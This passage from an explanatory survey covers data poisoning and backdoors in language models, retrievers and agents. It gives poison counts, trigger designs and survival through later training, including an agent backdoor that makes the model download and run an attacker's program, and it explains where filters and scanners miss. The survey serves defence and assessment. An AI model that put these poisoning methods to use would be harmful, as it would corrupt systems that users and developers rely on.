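The larger model trained on 20 times as much text, so it received 20 times as much poison at the same poisoning rate. It appears far more vulnerable than the small model at the lower rates, but the gap mostly disappears when the amounts of poison are similar. About 260,000 poisoned tokens moved the small model by 9.5 points, and about 520,000 moved the large one by 11.2.

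Instruction tuning weakened the effect most in the larger models. The gaps that remained at 1.3 billion weights are small for a test with 20 questions per pair of companies. They may still be real, since the average over the three pairs shifted towards the attacker's company at all five model sizes and all three poison rates. The poison in those tests looked like a chat transcript. When Graf and colleagues removed the question and answer labels, the largest model still shifted by 18.2 points before tuning but showed no increase afterwards.

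An attacker can keep tuning from removing the effect by poisoning the tuning data itself. *PoisonForge* (2026) studies attackers who add a few instruction-and-response pairs so that a model mentions a chosen name in its answers on one kind of task but behaves normally on others. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used fine-tuning data to make several models, including GPT-4.1, favour a chosen person, country or religion.

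Added text can therefore change what a modern language model associates with a name. But Graf and colleagues' comments openly recommended one company over the other, whereas the text used to attack GloVe only changed a word's neighbours and contained no claim about the word. None of these newer studies tested that kind of text on a language model.

### Poisoned retrievers and planted documents

Many AI systems now search with a retriever, a model that turns the query and every document into embeddings and returns the documents closest to the query. Attackers can interfere with it in three ways:

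| Attack | What the attacker changes | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Text or query–document pairs that the retriever learns from | After the next training run |
| Model poisoning | The retriever's weights | When someone installs the tampered model |
| Planting documents | The collection that the system searches | As soon as the system indexes them |

Planting documents is not data poisoning, because the retriever never trains on them. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024) draws the same distinction. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) explains that the attacker writes passages whose embeddings lie close to those of the queries they expect. Retrieval papers call this "corpus poisoning", but *Humpty Dumpty* uses the same phrase in its title for poisoning the training text.

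Some attacks require changing both the training data and the documents being searched. The applicant in the search experiment poisons the embedding's training text and submits a résumé that contains the invented word. *Backdoor Attacks on Dense Retrieval via Public and Unintentional Triggers* (2024) describes an attack that poisons part of a retriever's training data so that it links grammatical mistakes in queries with grammatical mistakes in passages. The attacker then plants ungrammatical passages in the index, and users who make a grammatical mistake in a query unknowingly activate the backdoor.

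Model poisoning can work without planted documents. *Apple of Sodom* (2022) showed early on how an attacker who controls training can backdoor sentence embeddings. In *Backdoor in the Loop*, Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) tampered with retrievers used by AI agents that search several times before answering, without changing the document collection. When a question contained the trigger, the retriever returned passages of little relevance, and the agent's answer-quality score fell by 18.8 to 30.9 points. Without the trigger, the score stayed within two points of the original. The attacker ran the training and poisoned about 9% of the examples, which is more control than an outsider would have.

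A team that gets suspicious search results can narrow down the cause by running the same retriever on trusted documents. If the bad results continue, the retriever is at fault. If they stop, someone has probably planted documents, although the retriever may also be poisoned, as in the attack that relies on grammatical mistakes.

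## Estimating how many poisoned documents a language model needs

Developers pretrain a language model on a huge collection of text, then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of chosen examples. Researchers first studied how many poisoned examples an attack needs in fine-tuning, because pretraining a model even once is expensive.

### Early counts from fine-tuning

A developer who notices that a model treats some phrase oddly can search the training data for that phrase. Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, built poison that such a search would miss. They wanted a sentiment classifier, which labels sentences as positive or negative, to call any sentence about a chosen film positive. They took negative sentences about the film, labelled them positive, and replaced tokens until none from the title remained. They chose each replacement by estimating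 how one training step on the new sentence would change the attacker's loss. This simplifies the two-level problem from the image attacks by cutting the inner training to a single step.

Fifty poisons that omitted the film's title, among 67,439 training examples, made the classifier mislabel 49% of negative sentences that named the film. Fifty poisons that contained the title made it mislabel all of them. Accuracy on other sentences fell by at most 0.1 percentage points.

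Changing what a model writes took more poisoned examples. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on about 50,000 Reddit comments and tried to make it write negatively about a particular phone. Even poisoned examples that named the phone had no effect until there were at least 50 of them. With 150 examples that never named it, nearly 20% of the model's texts about the phone were negative.

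In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), Wan, Wallace and colleagues showed that poisoning the training data for some tasks can cause errors on others. They fine-tuned models on ten datasets of about 500 examples each and put 20 to 400 poisoned examples into five of them. The poisoned examples were negative texts that mentioned a chosen name and were labeled positive. They tested the models on 13 other tasks, such as detecting hate speech. Models with 3 billion and 11 billion weights misclassified nearly 100% of negative texts containing the name. With 100 poisoned examples, the 3-billion-weight model made more than twice as many of these errors as a model with 770 million weights.

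A hundred poisons were about 2% of that training set, and the models trained on the whole set ten times. In pretraining, a model may train on a document only once. Neither study varied the amount of clean data, so the counts can't show whether a larger dataset would have protected the model.

### The 250-document result

Earlier pretraining experiments poisoned a fixed percentage of the data, often 0.1%. In a dataset of 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million poisoned tokens. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) instead kept the number of poisoned documents fixed as the amount of clean data grew.

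They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using a computing budget well. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice that amount. They repeated each of these setups with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds for each count, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document consisted of up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, the trigger (a short string that hardly ever occurs in normal writing), and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The attacker wants the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. To test this, the researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because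 the text was then noticeably broken.

The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The threshold for this attack therefore lies between 100 and 250 documents, and the researchers tested no number in that range.

The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens, or 420,000 tokens in all. Dividing by the size of each training set gives the share:

| Weights | Training tokens | Share of tokens that were poison |
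|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The poisoned share of the training data fell by a factor of about 22, and the attack worked equally well. However, the models in this table grow along with the data. If larger models learn more from each example, that could hide a protective effect of more clean data. The extra runs on half and twice the data help separate the effects of model size and clean data. At a fixed model size, a fourfold change in clean data made little difference, but these runs did not include the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models.

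### Why the count could matter more than the share

A likely explanation is that a rare trigger meets almost no competing evidence. Suppose $N$ poisoned documents contain the trigger followed by the payload, and $K$ clean documents contain the trigger followed by something ordinary. As with the encryption modes in code, a model that considered only the trigger would fit the data best by giving the payload a probability of

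$$\frac{N}{N+K}, \qquad K = fD$$

where $D$ is the number of clean documents and $f$ is the fraction of them that contain the trigger. The table shows this probability for 250 poisoned documents.

| How common the trigger is in clean text | 10 million clean documents | 1 billion clean documents |
|---|---|---|
| Never occurs | 100% | 100% |
| One document in a million | 96% | 20% |
| One document in 10,000 | 20% | 0.2% |

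An attacker who uses an invented string needs the same number of poisoned documents whatever the size of the dataset, but if the string is a phrase that people already use, the number grows with the dataset, as it does for the item-similarity recommender.

This explanation fits the result but hasn't been proven. By the formula, one document with an invented trigger would be enough, yet 100 failed. A model also needs repeated training steps to learn a link, and Souly and colleagues suspect that the number of separate steps containing poison matters. When they put more poison in each batch (the examples a model processes in one step), the attack needed more poison in total. None of their experiments varied how common the trigger was in clean text, which would test the explanation directly.

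### Fine-tuning with more clean data

Souly and colleagues repeated the comparison in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a public chat model, to obey harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The dataset ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The success rate roughly followed

$$0.86 \times n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and $\beta$ is the number of poisons. By this formula, a success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisons in 1,000 examples and 34 in 100,000. If the share were what mattered, the second figure would be about 3,000. The researchers warn that other formulas would fit the same results.

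Results were similar for GPT-3.5-turbo when the payload was an answer in German. The attack's success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Training settings made a larger difference than dataset size. Raising the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) by a factor of 16 cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

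In the Llama experiment, the added clean data consisted of harmless requests. The examples that directly opposed the backdoor were harmful requests without the trigger, which the model learned to refuse. The researchers always used equal numbers of these examples and poisons. The experiment shows that unrelated data offers little protection, but it did not test what happens when opposing examples far outnumber poisons.

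### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases where adding clean data made the attack stronger. In one case, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 600 requests to name a bird, each beginning with the same user's name and answered with a bird name that has been out of use since the 19th century. The model then answered that user's general questions in a 19th-century manner only 8.1% of the time. When they added 20,000 requests from other users, answered with current bird names, the rate rose to 71.9% for that user and stayed low for others.

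In the poisons, the task and the trigger always appear together, so the model can attribute the old-fashioned answers to either. Clean examples of the same task without the trigger leave the trigger as the only good explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple regression model, in which the strength of the backdoor is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data on exactly the same task. The constants $a$ and $c$ measure how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, and with $q = 1$, the formula gives:

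| Poisoned examples | Matching clean examples | Strength of the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 3% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 76% |
| 500 | 100,000 | 25% |
| 100 | 100,000 | 6% |

The experiments showed a similar pattern. In a test with number sequences, 5,000 poisoned examples had no effect alone, but the attack succeeded 72% of the time when they were combined with 100,000 matching clean examples. Replacing the matching examples with unrelated instructions brought the rate back to zero. The attack needed at least about 500 poisoned examples, however much clean data there was, and it weakened once the average batch contained less than one.

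Here too, an attack needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, but that number depends on the other training data. A developer who trains a test model on suspicious examples alone could wrongly conclude that they are harmless. The language-model experiments covered only fine-tuning, on two small models. Clarke and colleagues also cite a study of human-feedback data in which poisoning less than about 5% of the data failed to plant a backdoor that worked on every request, so the share of poisoned data can still matter in some kinds of training.

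The poisoned share of the data probably also matters for an attacker who only wants to make a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share $\varepsilon$ of the pretraining tokens and measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text. The rise followed a power law, $C\varepsilon^a$. Standard theory predicts $a = 2$, because a little poison shifts the weights in proportion to $\varepsilon$ and the loss near its lowest point grows with the square of the shift. The measured exponents were not whole numbers and changed with model size and during training. Halder and colleagues did not test a backdoor or whether a fixed number of poisoned documents does less harm in a larger dataset. The latter seems likely, since every clean document competes with this kind of poison.

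### Whether the poison survives later training

Souly and colleagues did not put the models they poisoned with 250 documents through the later training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot or an agent, so their result covers only the pretrained stage.

Their other experiments show that clean training can weaken a backdoor. They took a half-trained public model, Pythia, taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger, and then continued pretraining on clean text. The backdoor's success rate fell slowly, and the speed depended on how the poison had been spread. In fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples after the poisoned ones reduced the success rate almost to zero.

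They also simulated safety training with examples of German questions answered in English. A hundred of these cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and the full set of 2,000 almost eliminated it in Pythia. However, these examples directly oppose the payload, and a developer who didn't know the payload was German would have no reason to choose them.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, had already tested survival more realistically. They pretrained models with between 604 million and 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poison. They then trained the models on clean examples of helpful and safe answers, and on pairs of answers with the better one marked. The attacks had four different goals:

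- **Writing gibberish after a trigger.** This survived, and the poisoned models produced gibberish for up to 100% of prompts.
- **Repeating a hidden prompt after a trigger.** This survived too. Above one billion weights, it extracted more of the prompt than a handwritten attack on a clean model.
- **Preferring one product, or stating a false fact, without a trigger.** A consistent bias remained.
- **Obeying harmful requests after a trigger.** Safety training removed this. The trigger still often made the model write incoherently, and the researchers suspect that their models were too weak to learn the full behaviour.

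They also tested the gibberish attack with less poison. It clearly survived at 0.001% of the training data, or one million tokens, but they don't claim the same for 0.0001%, or 100,000 tokens. Souly and colleagues' threshold lies between 168,000 and 420,000 tokens, so the two studies agree fairly well. But every model in the older study trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so its results are equally consistent with the attack needing a fixed amount of poison or a fixed share of the training data.

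### Larger models and harder behaviours

Davies and Gal (2025), who worked on the 250-document experiment, wrote in a summary that 250 documents can plant a backdoor however large the model or its training data. The evidence covers only models with up to 13 billion weights, trained on up to 260 billion tokens. Leading models in 2026 are much larger and train on trillions of tokens.

*Gaperon* (2025) extends the evidence to models with 24 billion weights. The developers of these French and English language models planted harmless triggers during pretraining that made the models switch from English to French or German. The triggers worked more than 89% of the time in the model with 1.5 billion weights and more than 98% of the time in those with 8 billion and 24 billion. Each trigger had 25,600 poisoned samples, about a hundred times as many as Souly and colleagues needed. The test therefore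 shows that larger models can learn such a link, but it does not show whether 250 samples would have been enough.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether poisoning only the pretraining data could make an agent run an attacker's command. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into command-line agents using only clean data. The payload was a command that downloads and runs a program of the attacker's choice. They counted an attack on a prompt as successful if at least one of 32 attempts contained the command.

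With 0.1% poison, the largest model issued the command on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was a type of file path that the target's own computers would produce, and on 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string hidden in material the agent read. The gap doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that rare triggers are easiest, because the file path was part of the user's request, while the rare string was in an unrelated note. Such file paths are probably uncommon in web text too.

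Every model received the same amount of poison, but the attack succeeded more often on larger models, rising from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7% for the file path. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, though they could not test this. Models trained without poison never issued the command.

They also trained the largest model with less poison and the rare string as the trigger. With 2,500 poisoned documents, it issued the command on 1.4% of prompts. This was a single run, and twenty times as much poison (0.01%) gave only 0.8%, so the exact figures are unreliable. But the backdoor was very weak even with ten times as many poisoned documents as in the gibberish experiment.

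### The same volume of text, different results

Counting documents can mislead, because those 2,500 documents averaged only 200 tokens and together contained about as much text as the 250 long ones. The table compares experiments by total text, and its brand preference results come from Graf and colleagues.

| Behaviour | Weights | Poisoned tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a rare string | 13 billion | 420,000 | Works, before any later training |
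| Gibberish after a rare string | 604 million to 7 billion | 1,000,000 | Works, after chat training |
| Running a command after a rare string | 4 billion | 500,000 | 1.4% of prompts with 32 attempts each, after agent training |
| Preferring one of two brands | 1.3 billion | 520,000 | +11.2 points, or +2.3 after instruction tuning |

The models and training methods differ, but the gap between gibberish and the other behaviours is very large. Gibberish is close to the easiest possible payload, since any nonsense counts as success. A command has to be exact, and the model must produce it in a format introduced later in training.

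Brand preference has no rare trigger, and the web already contains plenty of text about well-known companies. If the competing-evidence argument is right, the share of poisoned documents should therefore matter more here. Results from Graf and colleagues' smallest and largest models suggested otherwise, and their model with 709 million weights allows a closer comparison.

| Weights | Poisoned tokens | Share | Shift before tuning | Shift after tuning |
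|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 260,000 | 0.01% | +9.5 | +5.5 |
| 709 million | 284,000 | 0.001% | +11.1 | +1.5 |
| 65 million | 2.6 million | 0.1% | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 709 million | 2.8 million | 0.01% | +17.6 | +2.7 |

Before tuning, models trained on similar numbers of poisoned documents shifted by similar amounts, even though the poisoned share of their training data differed tenfold. The number of poisoned documents therefore seems to matter more than their share here too. This may be because pages comparing the two companies are much rarer than pages mentioning either, so little clean text countered the poison on the test questions. The larger model may also have learned more from each token, which would have offset the extra clean text. These runs can't distinguish between the two explanations.

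At roughly 50 tokens per comment, 284,000 tokens would be about 5,700 comments. Instruction tuning removed most of their effect in the larger model. The poisoned data also repeated only 40 different texts for each pair of companies. An attacker who wants to change a model's answers about a familiar subject would probably need thousands of documents, and possibly far more for the change to last.

### Making an estimate for a new model

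An assessor can start from the measured case that most resembles the feared behaviour and scale it in two ways. One assumes that the attacker needs the same number of documents as in the experiment, and the other that they need the same share. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, this gives:

| Measured case | Same number | Same share |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a rare string (13 billion weights) | 250 documents | about 9,600 documents |
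| Command after a file path, 92.7% success (4 billion weights) | 500,000 documents | 50 million documents |

The second column isn't a guaranteed minimum, because Hu and colleagues found that larger models were easier to poison and didn't test how few documents would be enough for the file path. The third column is too pessimistic for the attacker if the clean data contains little that competes with the payload. The assessor can check this by searching the data for the trigger and looking at what usually follows it.

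These counts include only documents that reach training, and most attempts to insert one fail. At Graf and colleagues' inclusion rate for comments, inserting 9,600 documents would take about 7.4 million attempts, and inserting 250 would take about 190,000. Both figures may be too low, because the inclusion rate comes from short, fluent comments, whereas the 250 documents were long and mostly gibberish, and Souly and colleagues put them straight into the training set. The 250 documents total 420,000 tokens, equivalent to about 8,400 short comments.

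A developer can measure much of this instead of guessing. Zhang and colleagues suggest planting harmless backdoors in large training runs at several poisoning rates, and the *Gaperon* developers did something similar at a single rate. One run can probably hold several backdoors, since Clarke and colleagues taught one model five at once, each with its own trigger. The developer could plant separate triggers in 50, 100, 250 and 1,000 documents, base some on common phrases, and include one payload that requires a precise action. Testing after pretraining and after each later stage would show which backdoors survive.

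Someone who can't add anything to the main run can train smaller models on two sizes of clean dataset and find how many poisons each needs. Suppose an attack takes 200 documents, and 280 when there is four times as much clean data. If the number needed grows as $D^s$, then

$$s = \frac{\log(280/200)}{\log 4} \approx 0.24$$

The exponent would be 0 if only the number of poisoned documents mattered, and 1 if only their share of the dataset did. For a dataset 40 times the size of the first, an exponent of 0.24 predicts $200 \times 40^{0.24}$, or roughly 490 documents. Two points can't confirm that the growth follows this curve, and a larger model may learn faster, so the assessor should repeat the test at a third dataset size and with a second model before relying on this estimate.

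## Screening text and checking answers

One person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need more than 5,000 years to read one trillion tokens, or about 750 billion words, so developers have to screen pretraining text automatically. A reviewer of image data can compare each picture with its label, but web text has no labels to check false sentences against. False sentences can also be as fluent as true ones, and text that shifts a word's embedding may consist of sentences that each look harmless and have an effect only in large numbers.

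It makes sense to start with cheap checks that can cover the whole corpus and finish with the model itself:

1. Record where each piece of text came from.
2. Remove duplicates and near-duplicates.
3. Filter out unlikely text.
4. Check factual claims on subjects where a false answer could hurt someone.
5. Test the trained model, including for triggers that nobody knows about.

### Recording sources

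The record should cover parts of a page as well as the whole page, because a planted comment will hardly change a filter's score for the whole page. Graf and colleagues propose extracting comments separately, so that a developer can drop them or filter them more strictly. They also propose giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing each page with an older copy to find newly added comments. Dropping comments would remove a lot of genuine discussion.

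Website operators can help too. WordPress runs 85% of the pages that Graf and colleagues found to have comments, so stricter default settings in WordPress could make a comment campaign much harder.

### Removing duplicates

An attacker who posts the same text many times creates duplicates, which developers already remove for other reasons. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) found that near-duplicates made up 3.04% of C4, a large collection of web pages, and 13.63% of a collection of news articles. One group in C4 contained 250,933 near-duplicates.

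Duplicate removal does little against planted comments, however. When Graf and colleagues added a filter for duplicate pages, just as much of their poison survived, because posting the same comment under two different articles doesn't make the pages duplicates. Some developers also delete any run of 50 tokens that occurs more than once. That could catch long copied passages, but many planted comments would be too short.

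Copies that survive deduplication can still affect the model. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) found that deduplication reduced memorisation of passages that originally occurred up to about 100 times, but not of those that occurred more often. One likely reason is that it missed some near-copies. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) showed that slightly different copies of a passage add to a model's memorisation of it almost as much as exact copies do.

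### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how unlikely a language model finds a piece of text. For a text of $n$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$, it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives each token after seeing the ones before it. If every token in a four-token sentence has a probability of 1 in 10, the perplexity is 10. Suppose someone inserts a strange token with a probability of 1 in 100,000, and the other probabilities stay the same. The perplexity rises to 63.

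The same token in a text of 1,000 ordinary tokens would raise the perplexity only from 10 to 10.09. A filter that scores whole documents can therefore find pages of gibberish but will miss a short trigger in a normal article.

The text that Schuster and colleagues used to move word embeddings was a good target for such a filter because it was ungrammatical. They scored tweets with GPT-2 and set the threshold to remove 80% of the attack text, which also removed 20% of the real tweets. At those rates, a developer with 2,500 planted sequences among 45 million tweets would delete about nine million real tweets and still keep 500 of the planted sequences.

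A harsher filter, which discarded half of the corpus, cut the share of cases in which the attack made an invented word a close neighbour of its target from 95% to 25%. After filtering, most of the invented words appeared fewer than five times, too few to get an embedding. When the poison sounded more natural, a filter had to discard more of the corpus, up to 70%, to remove 80% of the attack text.

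Filters can catch poisoned text that isn't written to look natural, but they can miss fluent poison. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), an off-the-shelf quality classifier rated every poisoned text as low quality. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) studied poison in training data advertised as improving benchmark scores. The poisoned inputs had lower perplexity than the clean ones. A perplexity filter set to flag at most 5% of clean examples caught 2.8% of one set of poisons and none of another, which is worse than deleting examples at random.

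### Filtering by training loss

Wan and colleagues suggested removing the fine-tuning examples that are hardest for a model to learn. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* tested this on three tasks and found that a poisoned example had a higher loss than a clean one 2.9% of the time on one task and practically never on the other two. The poison was easier to learn than the clean data, so a filter that removed the examples with the lowest loss would have found nearly all of it.

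Loss doesn't always help a defender find poisoned examples. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) tested poison that teaches a model to refuse certain requests, using a training set of 10,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. Removing the half with the highest loss eliminated 48% of the poison. Removing the other half would have eliminated 52%, so filtering by loss in either direction was about as effective as removing half the examples at random.

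### Removing out-of-place words

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, used perplexity to find individual words. Their method mainly screens the text that users give a finished model, although a developer can also run it on training data. It gives each word a suspicion score:

$$f_i = p_0 - p_i$$

Here $p_0$ is the perplexity of the whole sentence and $p_i$ is its perplexity without word $i$. In the five-token example, removing the strange token lowers the perplexity from 63 to 10, so its score is 53. Removing an ordinary token leaves the strange one in a shorter sentence, so the perplexity rises to 100 and the score is −37. ONION deletes every word whose score is above a threshold, which the defender sets as low as possible without hurting accuracy on clean text.

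Qi and colleagues tested it on classifiers for film reviews, offensive tweets and news topics. On average, it cut the attack success rate by 56 percentage points and accuracy on clean text by about one point, but the effect depended on the trigger.

| Trigger inserted into the text | Average fall in attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Rare words | 49 points |
| Moderately common words | 78 points |
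| Common words | 65 points |
| A whole sentence | 38 points |

Common words stood out because the attacks inserted them where they didn't belong. An inserted sentence is harder to remove because its words fit together, so deleting one word may hardly change the perplexity. By the same reasoning, ONION has little to detect when the trigger is a topic, a writing style or a company's name in a normal sentence.

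ONION missed many triggers even when they were rare words. In one attack on the film reviews, it removed 76% of the trigger words, and 56% of all the words it removed were triggers. The attack still succeeded on 38% of reviews, including every review in which the trigger word remained. Most of the other words that ONION deleted were also rare. Deleting them did little harm when the task was to tell good reviews from bad, but deleting an unusual drug name from a medical question could change the answer.

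### Checking medical claims

Perplexity can't show whether a fluent sentence is true. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) explains this for documents that a system searches, and the same applies to training text. A language model wrote the paper's false passages, so they read naturally. Perplexity screening did worse than chance at separating them from clean passages, and removing exact duplicates caught none of them because each was worded differently.

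AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) summarises a *Nature Medicine* study in which Alber, Yang and colleagues planted false medical information in a popular training dataset. The hospital system NYU Langone, whose researchers led the study, identifies the dataset as the Pile, a large public text collection. Replacing as little as 0.001% of the training data with misinformation significantly increased the risk of medically harmful answers. In a dataset of one trillion tokens, that would be ten million.

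The usual public benchmarks for medical models did not reveal the poisoning. One plausible reason is that their questions are spread across all of medicine, while an attacker can concentrate on a few subjects. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* concludes that developers shouldn't treat benchmark scores as the main sign that a model is safe, and recommends testing models directly for planted misinformation.

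Alber and colleagues instead checked the model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between named things, such as a drug and the disease it treats. The check can run while the model is in use and doesn't require finding the poisoned data first. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content from poisoned models.

A hospital would also need to measure how many correct answers the check flags, especially about new treatments that the graph may not yet include. The approach suits medicine because experts have already recorded many of the relevant facts. It would help little against poison that makes a model prefer one car brand, because there is often no agreed fact to look up.

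### Filtering with language models

Defenders can use language models to check the meaning of training text as well as its style. Draganov and colleagues found that a language-model judge, or a simple comparison of word frequencies, stopped standard poison in fine-tuning data. But one kind of poison survived all 11 of the data filters and rewriting methods they tried, even when the judge had a full description of the attack.

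That result probably overstates the danger to a developer who combines many sources. Most of the datasets in the study consisted entirely of poisoned examples, and the attack's success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than the number, so mixing in clean data should weaken it. Auditing the finished model by questioning it sometimes revealed the attack, but this worked less well when the behaviour depended on a trigger.

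Filtering is more promising when the unwanted text has a recognisable subject. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) used several stages of filtering to remove text on dangerous biology from pretraining data. The models kept their general abilities, and they still performed poorly on the subject after 300 million tokens of further training on it. Poison is harder to filter this way, because a false claim about a vaccine is on the same topic as the true ones, and a filter that removed everything on the topic would remove the accurate information too.

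### Searching a trained model for unknown triggers

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token phrases, so a tester can't try every possible trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reviews earlier attempts to search more cleverly. In one competition, a gradient-guided search recovered about 16% of the triggers, roughly the same as trying random sentences.

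Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, made the search manageable by getting the model to reproduce its own training data. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, works in four steps:

1. **Collect memorised text.** Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 settings for how it chooses words. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned examples, trigger included.
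2. **Find recurring fragments.** Group similar outputs and keep the short strings that many of them share.
3. **Score each fragment.** Put it in front of ordinary prompts and look for signs of a trigger. The model's output should become more predictable and differ from its normal answer, and the model should process the fragment almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
4. **Test the ten most suspicious fragments.** Compare the model's answers with and without them.

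The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed sentence, and 5 of 6 that made it write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models tested, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. Part of a trigger was often enough to activate the backdoor, so the search doesn't have to recover the exact trigger.

These models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights and learned their backdoors in fine-tuning. A model may be less likely to reproduce a few hundred poisoned documents from a huge pretraining set. The last step also requires a way to recognise bad behaviour. The researchers used separate scores for repeated sentences and insecure code, so a tester worried about biased advice would have to design a new score.

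The scanner is mainly suited to triggers that are fixed strings. Triggers based on meaning, such as a prompt that mentions a future year, can take many forms. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover such triggers from a model's internal features when they already knew what bad behaviour the trigger caused. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

A method that doesn't find a backdoor's trigger may still show an investigator which subject to explore. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that looks for prompts related to the trigger. For a public test model with a trigger about deployment, the method ranked a group of deployment-related phrases first, although none of them activated the backdoor.

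Khilar's own method compares the suspect model's weights with those of the model it was fine-tuned from, without running the suspect model. It scores each token in the vocabulary by how strongly the weight changes act on it. The raw ranking is nearly useless, because even two unrelated clean fine-tunes produce similar rankings. Khilar therefore looks for tokens that score far above their own average across a few clean fine-tunes. The top-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models, one of which had a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens.

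Attackers who knew about this test and controlled the training could defeat it while keeping a working backdoor. Someone who only contributes data lacks that control, so the method may be more useful against data poisoning than against model poisoning. It has not yet worked on models with much more than a billion weights, or on poison introduced during pretraining. Developers could plant harmless backdoors in a training run, as the *Gaperon* team did, and count how many of the triggers each scanner finds before relying on it to clear a model.

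## Deciding which lessons from image attacks carry over

Researchers developed two-level optimisation and two detectors, activation clustering and spectral signatures, mainly for image classifiers, then tried them on recommenders, code and text. Optimisation worked again with some changes, but the detectors mostly failed on code. Differences between the kinds of data partly explain these results. Image models that learn from captions complicate this explanation, because in some ways they resemble text models more than they resemble image classifiers.

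### Pixels, words and clicks

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and an attacker can change each one slightly without most people noticing. Text can't be changed in such small steps, and Fendley and colleagues point out that inserting the word "no" can completely change what a reader understands. Attackers who want a text to keep its meaning therefore swap in synonyms or rewrite whole sentences. Click data for a recommender can't be changed slightly either, because a fake account either clicked on an item or didn't.

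This is why attackers can't apply gradients directly to such data. A gradient predicts the effect of a very small change. An image attacker can make that change, compute a new gradient and repeat, but there is no word one hundredth of the way from "good" to "bad". Attackers have replaced the small steps in several ways:

- **Rounding.** An attacker can treat each click as a number between 0 and 1, follow the gradient, and round at the end. If the best solution puts 0.3 on each of 60 items, ordinary rounding leaves an empty profile, so the attacker has to keep the highest-scoring items instead.
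- **Ranking word swaps.** Replacing word $a$ with word $b$ changes the attacker's loss by roughly $(e_b - e_a)\cdot g$, where $e_a$ and $e_b$ are the words' embeddings and $g$ is the gradient at that position. The estimate can be poor if the embeddings are far apart, so the attacker tries out the best candidates.
- **Searching in jumps.** The search that Schuster and colleagues used to move word embeddings tries 30 sizes of increase for each co-occurrence count, from 0.2 to 6.

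The jumps have to be large because small ones can have no effect. Suppose a co-occurrence affects the embedding only once its count $c$ passes 4, and that its weight is then $\log(c/4)$. At a count of 1, adding 0.2 does nothing, so the gradient is zero. Adding 6 brings the count to 7 and the weight to 0.56, an improvement that a method testing only small changes would miss.

Many attacks on code and language models involve no optimisation. The 250-document attack, for example, used random tokens. Keeping the weights secret therefore protects these models less than it would protect an image classifier against feature collision.

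### Labels, rankings and generated output

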